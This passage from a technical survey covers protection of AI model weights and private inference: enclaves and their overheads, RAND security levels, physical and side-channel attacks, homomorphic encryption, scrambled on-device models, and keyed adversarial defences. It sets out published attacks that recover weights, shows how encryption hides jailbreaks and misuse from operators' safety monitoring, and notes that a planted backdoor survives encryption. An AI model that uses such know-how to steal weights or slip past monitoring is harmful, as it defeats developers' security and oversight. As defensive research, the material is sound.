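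Loading a model is also slow, because all of its weights have to cross the encrypted link. This hardly matters if the model then runs for weeks, but it does when models are swapped often. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped models in and out of an H100 for *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, and throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection.

A well-tuned system for a large model therefore loses a few percent of its speed, and a badly tuned one loses a third or more. Several of the smallest reported losses come from companies with an interest in the technology. NVIDIA makes the chips, and its headline figure of 98% of normal speed is near the top of its own results, which range from 92.5% to 99%.

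### Training in an enclave

Protected hardware slows training more, because the GPUs have to combine their results at every step. Asad and Grunseid found that training steps on eight B200s took 11% to 13% longer with 16-bit numbers and 24% longer with 8-bit numbers. Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil runs models in enclaves for customers, found that fine-tuning throughput on eight GPUs fell by 18% and 21% when they trained all of a model's weights, and by 30% and 32% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The drop is larger with LoRA because each step has less calculation but needs almost as much coordination.

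These figures are much better than the earliest ones. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), training steps on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long as normal on average. Sending fewer, larger messages helped, but GPT-2-XL, an old model with about 1.5 billion parameters, still trained three times more slowly than normal.

None of these tests used more than eight GPUs, while a large pretraining run uses thousands spread over many servers. Protection stops network cards from exchanging data with GPUs directly, so the data has to pass through the main processor. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between protected H100 servers, compared with 40 gigabytes per second without protection. Newer standards should let devices join an enclave and exchange data directly. Until those standards are widely used, pretraining a frontier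 model inside enclaves would probably be very slow.

A developer who protects only the finished model leaves the weights exposed during training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that fine-tuning and other later stages of training need the same protection as everyday use.

### What developers have adopted

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends keeping weights encrypted during use as a defence against attackers who have already broken into the servers. It says that enclaves could in principle protect a model at every stage from pretraining onwards, but that it is easier to start by using them when the model answers users' requests.

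*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes Anthropic's own design, which the company calls early research. Most of Anthropic's server software would stay outside the protected area, where engineers could change it freely. A small program inside would decrypt the weights and prompts, pass them to the AI chip and encrypt the answers. It would run only code that several engineers had reviewed. Because not all AI chips fully support confidential computing, Anthropic would still rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines.

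Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for a phone. The phone sends a request only after checking that a server is running software listed in a public log, and outside researchers can inspect that software. Apple built the system to keep users' data private, even from Apple, more than to prevent model theft.

Commercial services now make similar promises. The AI company Cohere says in its *Security Model* that its Model Vault Encrypted product hides prompts and answers even from the operator of the servers. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents a third generation of the technology, in NVIDIA's Rubin chips, and a version for companies that build frontier models. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such a service by mid-2027.

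### RAND's security levels

How much protection a model needs depends on who might try to steal it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL3 criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and SL4 attackers such as state-sponsored groups. SL5 should stop the most capable states, even when the theft is one of their top priorities.

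Enclaves matter mainly for the top two levels. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise the report, it strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 where the technology is available, on three conditions:

- the enclave resists physical attacks
- the key to the weights is created inside the enclave and stays there
- the enclave runs only code that someone has specified in advance, audited and signed

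The second condition rules out the ordinary cloud key service in the seven steps above, because the key exists outside the enclave. The key service would also have to run in an enclave. SecurityWeek reported RAND's estimate that the necessary measures, including hardware that never lets decrypted weights out, could take five years to put in place.

### Physical attacks on memory

The first condition is in doubt. In 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the enclaves in Intel and AMD server processors. In all three, the attacker needs physical access to the machine to place a device between the processor and its memory modules. The attacks exploit compromises the manufacturers made for speed. For example, the processor encrypts the same data at the same memory address identically each time, so someone watching the connection can recognise repeats.

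WireTap and TEE.fail also recovered keys that processors use to sign attestations. This is more serious than reading one machine's memory, because someone with such a key can forge an attestation for a program running outside any enclave. A key service that accepts the signature will then release the decryption key for the weights. The attacks also weaken the GPU's protection, which relies on an enclave in the main processor.

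Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks lie outside their threat model, the list of attackers a product is meant to stop, which fairly describes what they had promised. But customers often buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the company that owns the building. Asad and Grunseid, for instance, include people with physical access among those the hardware keeps out, although they didn't test its security. If physical access defeats an enclave, customers still have to trust the provider's locks, cameras and staff. On the affected processors, an enclave alone doesn't meet RAND's conditions for SL4.

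### Side channels

Other attacks need no physical access. An enclave hides the contents of memory, but an attacker who controls the operating system outside it may still be able to track which parts of memory the program uses, and when. Such leaks are called side channels.

Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, recovered weights from a small neural network running in an Intel SGX enclave. Many networks use mathematical functions whose code takes a different path for large inputs than for small ones. The researchers watched which path the program took and chose inputs close to the point where it changed, which let them calculate the weights. They recovered every weight in the first layer to within 1% on average, using about 20 queries per weight.

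The network had 11 inputs. At 20 queries per weight, attacking a model with 8 billion weights would take 160 billion queries, even if the method worked on all its layers. The immediate danger is therefore to small, valuable models, such as fraud detectors or trading systems.

Programmers can prevent this kind of leak by making the program access memory in the same way whatever the secret values are, but this is usually slow. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method for training certain very wide networks inside Intel's TDX. It cut one training run from 208 hours with a general-purpose method to about 26 minutes. The method doesn't prevent leaks through timing or power use.

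### Which attackers an enclave keeps out

A sound enclave still stops the most likely thieves. A remote intruder who takes over the server's operating system can't simply copy the weights, nor can a remote administrator or another customer on the same machine. Without an enclave, any of them might copy them with ordinary tools, even if the stored files are encrypted.

An enclave is much weaker against someone who can open the server and work on it undisturbed, such as a dishonest technician, or a state that can send agents or compel the provider to help. It also can't stop an attacker who finds a bug in the program inside, takes over the key service or steals the manufacturer's signing keys, and it doesn't prevent distillation.

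An enclave also does not make a model safer to use. It runs a poisoned or easily fooled model just as it runs a sound one. If someone planted a backdoor before the developer encrypted the model, the trigger still works, and every attestation is still correct. Adversarial examples and jailbreaks still work because they arrive as ordinary encrypted requests.

Encryption can make misuse harder to notice, because an operator who can't read requests can't check them for jailbreaks. Any safety classifier then has to run inside the protected area or on the user's device. Anthropic suggests that the program guarding the weights might one day run the model only with a safety classifier's signed approval. Someone who controlled the rest of the server then couldn't use the model with its safety checks switched off.

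## Computing on encrypted data

An enclave decrypts data and relies on hardware to keep it hidden. Two cryptographic methods compute on data without decrypting it, so nobody has to trust the chip or the people who can open the server. Secret sharing splits each number among several computers, and homomorphic encryption does arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Both are far slower than an enclave, which slows a large model by only a few percent.

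### Splitting a number between two parties

Secret sharing uses arithmetic in which every result is the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, such as 101. To share the number 17, its owner picks a random number, say 60, and adds 58 to get back to 17, because 60 + 58 = 118 and 118 − 101 = 17. One party gets 60 and the other gets 58. Neither share alone reveals anything about the secret, since each possible secret from 0 to 100 fits exactly one value of the missing share.

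Suppose the parties want to multiply the secret by 3. Each multiplies its own share:

60 × 3 = 180, which leaves 79

58 × 3 = 174, which leaves 73

The results add up to 152, which leaves 51, or 17 × 3. The parties did not have to exchange messages until the end. Adding two shared secrets works the same way.

Multiplying two secrets is harder. If x is split into x₁ and x₂, and y into y₁ and y₂, then

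xy = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂

The first party can compute x₁y₁ and the second x₂y₂, but each middle term needs a share from both, and a party that handed over its share would give away the secret. The usual solution is to prepare random numbers u and v in advance, with their product w, and share all three. The parties then reveal x − u and y − v, which look random because u and v are random, and use

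xy = w + (x − u) · v + (y − v) · u + (x − u)(y − v)

Each term is now a shared number, a public number or a product of the two, so each party can finish the calculation alone. But every such multiplication uses up fresh random numbers and requires the parties to exchange messages. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, multiply values computed from the input by one another in every layer, so processing one short text can require sending tens of gigabytes. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites BOLT, a system that combines this approach with homomorphic encryption and took 91 seconds to process 128 tokens with BERT-Base, an old language model with 110 million parameters, even over a fast local network.

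Secret sharing also depends on the parties not working together. If they pool their shares, they can read everything.

### Adding noise and calculating anyway

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. Craig Gentry described the first workable system for arbitrary calculations in 2009. Most research on applying homomorphic encryption to language models now uses a later scheme called CKKS, which does approximate arithmetic on decimal numbers.

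A toy version shows the idea. The user has a secret key s = 1,234 and wants to encrypt 17, with 10 million as the limit for the arithmetic. The user multiplies the message by 100 to leave room for small errors, adds a little random noise e = 3, and hides the result behind the product of the key and a random number a = 5,432,109:

b = a · s + 100 · 17 + e = 3,224,209

The server receives a and b and can multiply both by 3 without knowing the key, which gives 6,296,327 and 9,672,627. The user then multiplies the first number by the key and subtracts the result from the second, which gives 5,109. Dividing by 100 gives 51.09, which rounds to 51. Without the noise, anyone who knew a few of the messages could calculate the key by ordinary algebra.

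The noise in this example grew from 3 to 9. Multiplying two encrypted numbers makes the noise grow faster. If 17 carries noise of 3 and 5 carries noise of 2, their scaled values are 1,703 and 502. The product, scaled back down by 100, is about 8,549 instead of 8,500, so the noise is now 49. Scaling down also divides the limit by 100, from 10 million to 100,000, which leaves less room for the next multiplication. After too many multiplications, the message no longer fits within the limit, and decryption gives nonsense.

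Gentry's solution was bootstrapping, which refreshes an encrypted number partway through a calculation. The server has an encrypted copy of the secret key and uses it to run the decryption procedure without seeing the result. The output is a new encryption of the same message, with room for more multiplications. In CKKS, bootstrapping leaves small errors in the message but restores the limit, so the noise again takes up only a small part of the range.

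Real systems replace the single numbers a, b and s with polynomials. In Jayashankar and colleagues' system, these have 65,536 coefficients, and one encrypted object holds 32,768 numbers. Processing a short text with BERT-Base takes 997 bootstraps, and Llama 3 8B takes 5,890. One bootstrap takes 19.5 milliseconds on an H100 graphics processor, so those for BERT-Base would take up about 19 of the whole calculation's 36 seconds.

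### Replacing activation functions with polynomials

CKKS can add and multiply encrypted numbers and move them around within a list, but it can't compare or divide them. Neural networks use both operations. ReLU, a common activation function, turns negative numbers into zero, which requires a comparison. Softmax, used in transformers to set how much attention each token gets, requires exponentials and a division. Developers therefore replace these functions with polynomials, which require only addition and multiplication.

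A polynomial is accurate only over a limited range. Take

eˣ ≈ 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6

At x = −0.5 the polynomial gives 0.604, and the true value is 0.607. At x = −4 it gives −5.67, but the true value is 0.018. A polynomial with more terms covers a wider range but needs more multiplications, and so more bootstrapping. In *THOR*, Moon, Yoo and colleagues approximate the exponential over a small range and then square the result repeatedly, rescaling as they go. In the example, squaring the value at −0.5 three times gives an estimate of 0.0178 for x = −4, close to the true value.

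Good approximations reduce accuracy only slightly on ordinary inputs. Jayashankar and colleagues measured 69.3% accuracy for BERT-Base, both with and without encryption, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They checked Llama 3 8B only on multiple-choice questions, because their system was limited to short prompts. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that encryption changed Llama 3 8B's final internal values by about 0.035%.

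Some developers change the model instead. According to Moon and colleagues, THE-X, the first transformer system based on homomorphic encryption, lost accuracy by using simpler functions and sent ReLU calculations back to the user, which revealed some intermediate results. Park, Lee and Lee designed a substitute for softmax that needs only one bootstrap, and report that a large BERT model with this substitute did better than the original. In *An End-to-End Homomorphically Encrypted Neural Network*, Florencio, Alencar and Lima (2025) report that their system reached only 82.5% of the ordinary model's accuracy on film reviews. Their design doesn't use CKKS's own addition and multiplication, so this figure is a poor guide to the other systems' accuracy.

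Nobody knows how well the polynomial approximations withstand attacks. An adversarial example could push a value outside the range where the approximation works, and the server would not detect this because it can't read the value. Jayashankar and colleagues leave this to future research. Until someone tests it, robust accuracy measured on the original model may not apply to the encrypted version.

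### What "encrypted model" can mean

In most of these systems, the user encrypts the input, the server computes on it with unencrypted weights, and the user decrypts the answer. An intruder can therefore copy the weights as easily as on any other server. The weights can be encrypted too, but multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one, and the person with the key must also decrypt every answer.

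| Arrangement | Who can read the input | Who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online service | User and operator | Operator |
| Usual homomorphic service | User | Operator |
| Developer encrypts both weights and input on a rented server | Developer | Developer |
| Input and weights split between two hosts | User | Developer |
| Enclave | User and the program inside | Developer and the program inside |

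The company with the job-sorting model could use the second arrangement to keep applications secret from the model's developer. The third would suit a developer that uses the model only on its own data but doesn't trust a cloud provider.

A homomorphic service still leaks some information. Jayashankar and colleagues assume that the server learns the length of the input and the number of tokens in the answer, and that everyone knows the model's architecture. Users still receive readable answers and can train an imitation of the model on them. The encryption also does not prove that the server ran the right model. A dishonest operator could substitute a cheaper model or return wrong results, whereas an enclave's attestation would at least show which program was running.

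### How long encrypted inference takes

The table shows how long several systems take to process 128 tokens. The unencrypted times, all from Jayashankar and colleagues, are for one chip of the same type.

| Model | Hardware | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | one A100 | 10.4 minutes | 0.009 s | Moon and colleagues |
| BERT-Base | one A100 | 66.1 s | 0.009 s | Jayashankar and colleagues |
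| BERT-Base | one A100 | 24.6 s | 0.009 s | You and colleagues |
| BERT-Base | eight H100s | 4.9 s | 0.007 s | You and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | one H100 | 370 s | 0.03 s | Jayashankar and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | one H100 | 94.5 s | 0.03 s | You and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | eight H100s | 25.3 s | 0.03 s | You and colleagues |

Progress has been quick. THOR appeared at a conference in 2025, and by November 2026 better software let You and colleagues run its published method about 25 times faster on the same type of chip. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a time of 366 seconds on one H100 for the Llama model, compared with 1,652 seconds for THOR's method.

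The best single-chip times are still about 3,000 times as long as the unencrypted ones. The Llama figures are for a model with eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they cover only reading the prompt and producing the first token of an answer. Every further token needs another run through the model, and storing the encrypted intermediate values efficiently between tokens is an unsolved problem.

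The average time per input can be much shorter than the wait for a result. *MOAI* (2026) reports 2.36 minutes per input for BERT on a graphics processor, but this is an average over 256 inputs processed together, and the whole batch takes about ten hours.

Memory is another obstacle. Llama 3 8B normally needs 16 GB at two bytes per weight. Converting its weights to the polynomial form that CKKS needs expands them to 112 TB. Jayashankar and colleagues compressed this to 982 GB by exploiting repeated patterns. They suggest using such systems for tasks where a delay of a minute doesn't matter, such as assessing a patient's genetic risk or searching a law firm's documents.

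### Dedicated chips

Intel developed Heracles, a chip for homomorphic encryption, under a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and demonstrated it in early 2026. Privacy Guides' *Intel’s Fully Homomorphic Encryption Chip Could Revolutionize Privacy* (2026) reports that the chip was 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a conventional Intel server processor on seven basic operations.

That speedup is nearly as large as the slowdown from encryption, but it doesn't mean that encrypted models will soon run at normal speed. It is measured against general-purpose processors, and graphics processors are already much faster than those at this work. The tests covered individual operations rather than a language model. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* describes the chip as a proof of concept, not yet a useful product.

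Other chip designs exist only in simulation. Jayashankar and colleagues found that eight of NVIDIA's B200 graphics processors matched the projected speed of one such design, CraterLake, and came within a factor of 4.4 of the fastest simulated design. They add that the simulated chips couldn't run Llama 3 8B, because the model doesn't fit in their memory.

### The 2026 result on structured lattices

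CKKS and most similar schemes are secure only if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Recovering the key from noisy numbers like those in the toy example means finding the grid point closest to a given point, which is very difficult in hundreds of dimensions. Practical schemes use structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern makes calculations faster but might help an attacker.

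Some cryptographers already distrusted that structure. A June post on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued that no expert would now base security on ideal lattices, the kind in Gentry's original system, although a well-known proof about Ring-LWE, the problem behind CKKS, assumes that problems on these lattices are hard.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its models, for some problems on structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that these include some versions of Ring-LWE. If n is the size of each structured component and the number of components is fixed, the running time is

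n^O(log n)

which grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and none on unstructured lattices.

The assessment finds that the algorithm does not threaten ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two current US standards for quantum-resistant encryption and signatures. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even their smallest versions. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) agrees that no practical attack exists and advises organisations that use the standards to change nothing for now.

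The Cryptography Incident Review Group does not mention homomorphic encryption, so its reassurance about the two standards doesn't extend to CKKS, but it doesn't say that CKKS is broken either. The new algorithm's advantage grows with n. The standards keep n at 256 and add components for more security, while the systems of Jayashankar and colleagues and You and colleagues use n = 65,536. The noise and the limit for the arithmetic also affect whether the algorithm beats older attacks at that size, and the group gives no estimate for such a case.

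The group expects the attack to improve. The attack would still need a large quantum computer, but someone could store encrypted inputs now and decrypt them if such a computer becomes available. This calls for caution with genetic data, which stay sensitive for decades. Splitting a number into random shares doesn't rely on lattices, or on any problem being hard to solve, although many secret-sharing systems use lattice encryption for other steps.

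### Screening what nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption hides harmful requests from a service's operator as well as harmless ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists three ways for a developer to detect misuse: classifiers, the model's internal activations, and human review of its outputs. None of these works in the ordinary way when the operator can't read the request, the answer or the intermediate computations.

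The server could run a classifier on the encrypted text, but the verdict would also be encrypted, and only the user could read it. In principle, the server could multiply the answer by the encrypted verdict, with 1 for "allowed" and 0 for "blocked", so that a blocked answer decrypts to zeros. A linear probe like the one Cunningham and colleagues use would need fairly little computation, because a weighted sum is the easiest calculation to do on encrypted values. But the operator would never learn that someone had tried to misuse the model, so it couldn't investigate or close the account, and a persistent attacker could keep trying until something worked.

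Encrypted training data causes a similar problem. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024) describes a way to fine-tune a language model on encrypted data by changing less than 1% of its parameters, and *Felid* (2026) proposes another design for encrypted fine-tuning. If the job-sorting company sends a developer 10,000 encrypted applications, the developer can't search them for keywords, look for unusual examples or have a language model judge them. The changes to the weights are encrypted too, so the developer can't test the finished model for a backdoor without the company's help.

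The company can filter its own data before encrypting it, which is enough if the company is honest and the only threat comes from its suppliers. Other defenses are needed when many contributors encrypt their data separately, or when a customer wants to train away a model's refusals. Training methods that limit the influence of any one example could still help against a few bad contributors, since they don't require anyone to read the data. But clipping a gradient means comparing its length with a limit, and the server would need a polynomial for that comparison as well.

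How much this conflict matters depends on what the model can do. A model that only scores job applications or estimates genetic risk can't explain how to make a weapon, so its operator loses little by not reading the inputs. The conflict is serious for general-purpose chatbots with dangerous knowledge, but the most capable of these are still far too large to run under homomorphic encryption at a useful speed.

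## Models that work only with a secret key

The enclave in a phone or laptop has little memory, and consumer graphics processors (GPUs) have no protected mode. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that running a whole model in such an enclave can make it up to 50 times slower. Developers who want to put a valuable model on customers' devices have therefore tried to split the work. The exposed GPU does most of the arithmetic, while the enclave holds a secret without which the model is supposed to be useless. Other researchers build a key into image classifiers to stop attackers from computing adversarial examples.

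### Thieves who start from a public model

The simplest split runs the most sensitive part of the model in the enclave and leaves the other weights exposed. Li and colleagues reviewed methods of this kind published from 2018 to 2023 and tested five, which protected the early layers, the middle layers, the late layers, the largest weights or the non-linear steps. The thief in their tests could read everything outside the enclave and send a limited number of queries. The thief could also download a public pretrained model, as the developer had done.

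They compared this thief with a black-box baseline, a thief who sees no weights and has to train a copy on the model's answers. Without protection, the stolen copy was 4.57 times as accurate as the baseline copy. With the five methods, it was still 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate, so even the best method removed only about a fifth of the thief's advantage. Fine-tuning on private data changes weights throughout a model, so hiding a few layers leaves much of what the model learned exposed.

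TEESlice separates the private part of a model from the public part before training instead of after. The developer leaves the public model unchanged on the GPU, adds small private "slices", and trains only those. A pruning step then shrinks the slices as far as accuracy allows, and the enclave runs them. The GPU holds only weights that anyone could download. Li and colleagues report the same protection as running the whole model in the enclave, with about a tenth of the computation. In *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), the original version of the study, attackers who knew where the slices were did no better than random guessing at whether an example had been in the training data. But developers have to train the model this way, so TEESlice can't protect one they have already finished.

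### Scrambling a layer and restoring its output

Scrambling the weights does work on a finished model. For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might have the weights W = [2 1; 0 3], where the semicolon starts a new row. For the input x = [1 2], the layer should output xW = [2 7].

The enclave picks two secret matrices, A = [1 1; 0 1] and B = [2 1; 1 1]. It computes the scrambled weights once and hands them to the GPU:

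A⁻¹WB = [2 0; 3 3]

When the input arrives, the enclave sends the GPU xA = [1 3] instead of x. The GPU multiplies this by the scrambled weights and returns [11 9]. The enclave multiplies that by B⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2] and gets [2 7], the right answer, because

(xA)(A⁻¹WB)B⁻¹ = xW

Someone who knows a few inputs and sees their scrambled versions could soon work out A, so a real scheme also has to mask each input with fresh random numbers.

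Multiplying by B⁻¹ to unscramble the output takes the enclave as much work as multiplying by W, which is the step the scheme was meant to spare it. Many schemes therefore use a B that only shuffles or rescales the columns, which is quick to undo but hides less. The alternative is to leave the output scrambled and build B⁻¹ into the next layer's weights, where it cancels the scrambling.

### Amulet and MirageNet

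*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) takes the second route. The enclave disguises the input, the GPU runs the whole scrambled model, and the enclave restores the final output. This system is unrelated to the *Amulet* that Waheed and colleagues used to test private fine-tuning.

Activation functions complicate this because ReLU, which zeroes negative numbers, doesn't work correctly on mixed values. If scrambling adds 2 and −1 to make 1, ReLU leaves the 1 unchanged, but applying ReLU before the addition would give 2. Amulet temporarily converts the mixed values into shuffled individual values, each multiplied by positive random numbers. ReLU can then act on each value separately, and the GPU converts the result back.

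Mao and colleagues tested 12 protected networks on a laptop. The networks took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as on an unprotected GPU, but ran eight to nine times faster than they did entirely inside the enclave. Their predicted classes did not change. The largest image network grew from 223 MB to 677 MB. The enclave also has to prepare new random masks for every run, ideally while the device is idle. Preparing them took 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2. Each token needs another run, so a 100-token answer could use masks that took 72 seconds to prepare.

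Mao and colleagues offer a proof that a thief learns nothing except the labels the model returns, but they did not measure how accurate a thief's copy would be. The proof's claim is too strong as stated. Applying ReLU on the GPU requires exposing which of the shuffled values are negative, which reveals at least how many there are. This falls far short of revealing the weights, but it is a reason to test the defense with an attempted theft as well as a proof.

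*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) protects image networks, whose weights come in small grids called kernels. It subtracts a secret combination of random kernels from each real one, adds decoys and shuffles the order. The enclave stores the instructions for reassembling the outputs. Throughput was 71.3% of a plain enclave-and-GPU pipeline's, and accuracy did not change.

The MirageNet paper measured theft by a thief with up to 10% of the training data. The copy's accuracy was 2.60 times the black-box baseline without protection and 0.56 times with it. A ratio below 1 does not mean extra protection, because a thief whose copy does worse than the baseline can discard the scrambled weights and get the baseline result. The 0.56 may only mean that the thief used the wrong attack. MirageNet's faster version also subtracts the same combination from every kernel in a layer, and structure shared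 across a layer has made it possible to break another scheme.

### Scrambling schemes broken in 2026

Shuffling and rescaling a model's weights leaves each column pointing in the same direction, so a thief can match it to a column in the public model. To prevent this, ArrowCloak, published in 2025, adds a different multiple of one secret mask to each column. Its designers argued that recovering the weights was then as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem involving noisy numbers on which much lattice encryption relies.

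Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, found a flaw in ArrowCloak's security argument. Its designers had rewritten their own problem to look like the hard one, but they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve the hard problem. Liu and colleagues recovered the weights of several models using only the scrambled versions and the public model, without querying the protected models. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of inputs. Using many masks instead of one made the copies worse, but the enclave had to store and compute more.

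In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ArrowCloak and four other published schemes on language and image models with 86 million to 1.5 billion parameters. All five schemes use some mixture of shuffling, rescaling and two kinds of mask that take little computation. The table shows the average accuracy of the thief's copy. Every thief had the public model and at most 1% as much labelled data as the developer used for training.

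| What else the thief had | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (black-box baseline) | 62.5% |
| Weights scrambled by one of the five schemes | 90.3% to 90.6% |
| Weights scrambled by all the operations together | 90.0% |
| Weights scrambled by Zhou and colleagues' new scheme | 62.2% |
| The plain weights | 91.1% |

Fine-tuning the scrambled weights without trying to unscramble them produced copies that were only about 40% accurate, so a designer who tried only this attack would have thought the schemes were secure.

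The new scheme mixes rows and columns together and takes about as long as ArrowCloak. Zhou and colleagues tested it only against the attack they had built for the older schemes, and they don't claim it is secure in general. Results also varied around the average. In one of the nine cases the scrambled weights raised the copy's accuracy from 51% to 67%, while in others they lowered it below the baseline. Zhou and colleagues did not test Amulet or MirageNet.

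The random numbers, or masks, that disguise each input can also be a weakness. To save time, some designs prepare a small set of secret masks in advance and combine them differently for each request. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, showed that these combinations are so predictable that they could recover the secrets of one layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about six minutes, without a public model to compare it with. Amulet instead makes new masks for every run, which is why they take so long to prepare.

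### Transforming images with a key

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, use a key against adversarial examples. Their program cuts each image into small blocks. A block of 4 by 4 pixels contains 48 colour values, and the program changes them in one of three ways:

- shuffle the 48 values into a secret order
- invert a secret half of them, so that a brightness of 10 out of 255 becomes 245
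- replace a secret half of them with encrypted values from a lookup table

The transformation treats every block the same way and leaves the blocks in place, so a network can still learn to recognise objects. The developer trains the classifier on transformed images and transforms each new image before classifying it. This is meant to stop an attacker without the key from calculating which changes to the original image would mislead the classifier.

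The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with 4-by-4 blocks and the usual limit of 8/255. The attacker had the classifier's weights and knew the method, but had to guess the key.

| Transformation | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.45% | 100% |
| Shuffling | 91.84% | 3.30% |
| Inversion | 93.41% | 4.64% |
| Encryption | 92.30% | 1.96% |

The encrypted version classified 91.48% of attacked images correctly without adversarial training, nearly 18 points more than the best adversarially trained model four years later. On ImageNet, it scored 72.18% on clean images and 71.43% on attacked ones. Results this far ahead of others usually mean that the attack used in the test was too weak.

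In their own figures for inversion, enlarging the blocks from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16 raises the number of possible keys from about 10¹³ to more than 10²²⁹, which should make guessing harder. Yet the success rate of an attacker with a guessed key rose from 4.64% to 98.98%. The number of keys therefore wasn't what protected the model with small blocks.

### Attacks that never learn the key

Many defences that alter images before classifying them have been broken, but AprilPyone and Kiya argued that theirs differs. In the broken defences, they said, the altered image still looks much like the original, so an attacker can ignore the alteration and still get a useful gradient. Their transformed images look quite different from the originals. They also tried adaptive attacks of their own, such as averaging gradients over 30 guessed keys, and reported that the defence withstood them.

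In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) tested the shuffling version with a stronger adaptive attack. Their attacker had the weights and the training images but not the key, as AprilPyone and Kiya's rules allow. The attack bypassed the secret step without guessing the key. The classifier got 96.98% of clean images right and 0.00% of attacked ones.

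Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind also proposed a keyed defence, LINAC. It fits a small neural network to each image from a secret starting point and passes some of that network's internal values to the classifier. Guessing the key did not work. Across 100,000 random keys, the classifier averaged about 30% accuracy, compared with 93.08% with the right one. But its robust accuracy fell as the attacks improved, from 81.9% against attacks prepared on an ordinary classifier to 37.0% against attacks prepared on 23 different models and 35.3% against the attack that had broken shuffling. LINAC also needs as much computing per image as a very large classifier.

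The attack produced a version of the LINAC classifier that worked without the key. It classified 95.35% of clean images correctly, slightly more than the original did with the key, but its robust accuracy was zero. Someone who has the weights and the training data can therefore use such a model without the key. Rusu and colleagues concluded that the classifier itself was not robust, and that the transformation only made attacks harder to compute.

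The key's secrecy matters only because it hides the gradient, which several broken defences had also hidden in other ways. Rusu and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that robustness could depend on problems that are hard to compute, as encryption does, but nobody had yet built such an image classifier. They did not test the version with encrypted values, which might resist attacks better than shuffling did.

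Both studies also assume that the attacker never sees an answer computed with the correct key. A public service can hardly meet this condition, because it sends such answers to every customer, and they are all an attacker needs for a query-based attack.

### When the key leaks

If the image key leaks, the attacker can apply the transformation exactly and calculate gradients through the shuffling as easily as through any other layer. That leaves a classifier with no adversarial training and almost no robustness. AprilPyone and Kiya designed the key to be replaceable, but replacing it means retraining the model, whereas the master key of an encrypted weight file is quick to replace. They suggest using the method in self-driving cars, with the key stored in the car. If all the cars share a model, someone who extracts the key from one car has the key for all of them, and the manufacturer has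 to train a new model and install it in every car.

A leak from the enclave that holds a scrambled model's secrets is worse, because the thief can restore the original weights and keep them even if the model is scrambled again with new secrets. Some schemes change their secrets every few requests as a precaution, but each change gives the device's owner another scrambled version of the same weights. Zhou and colleagues' attack worked partly by comparing these versions.
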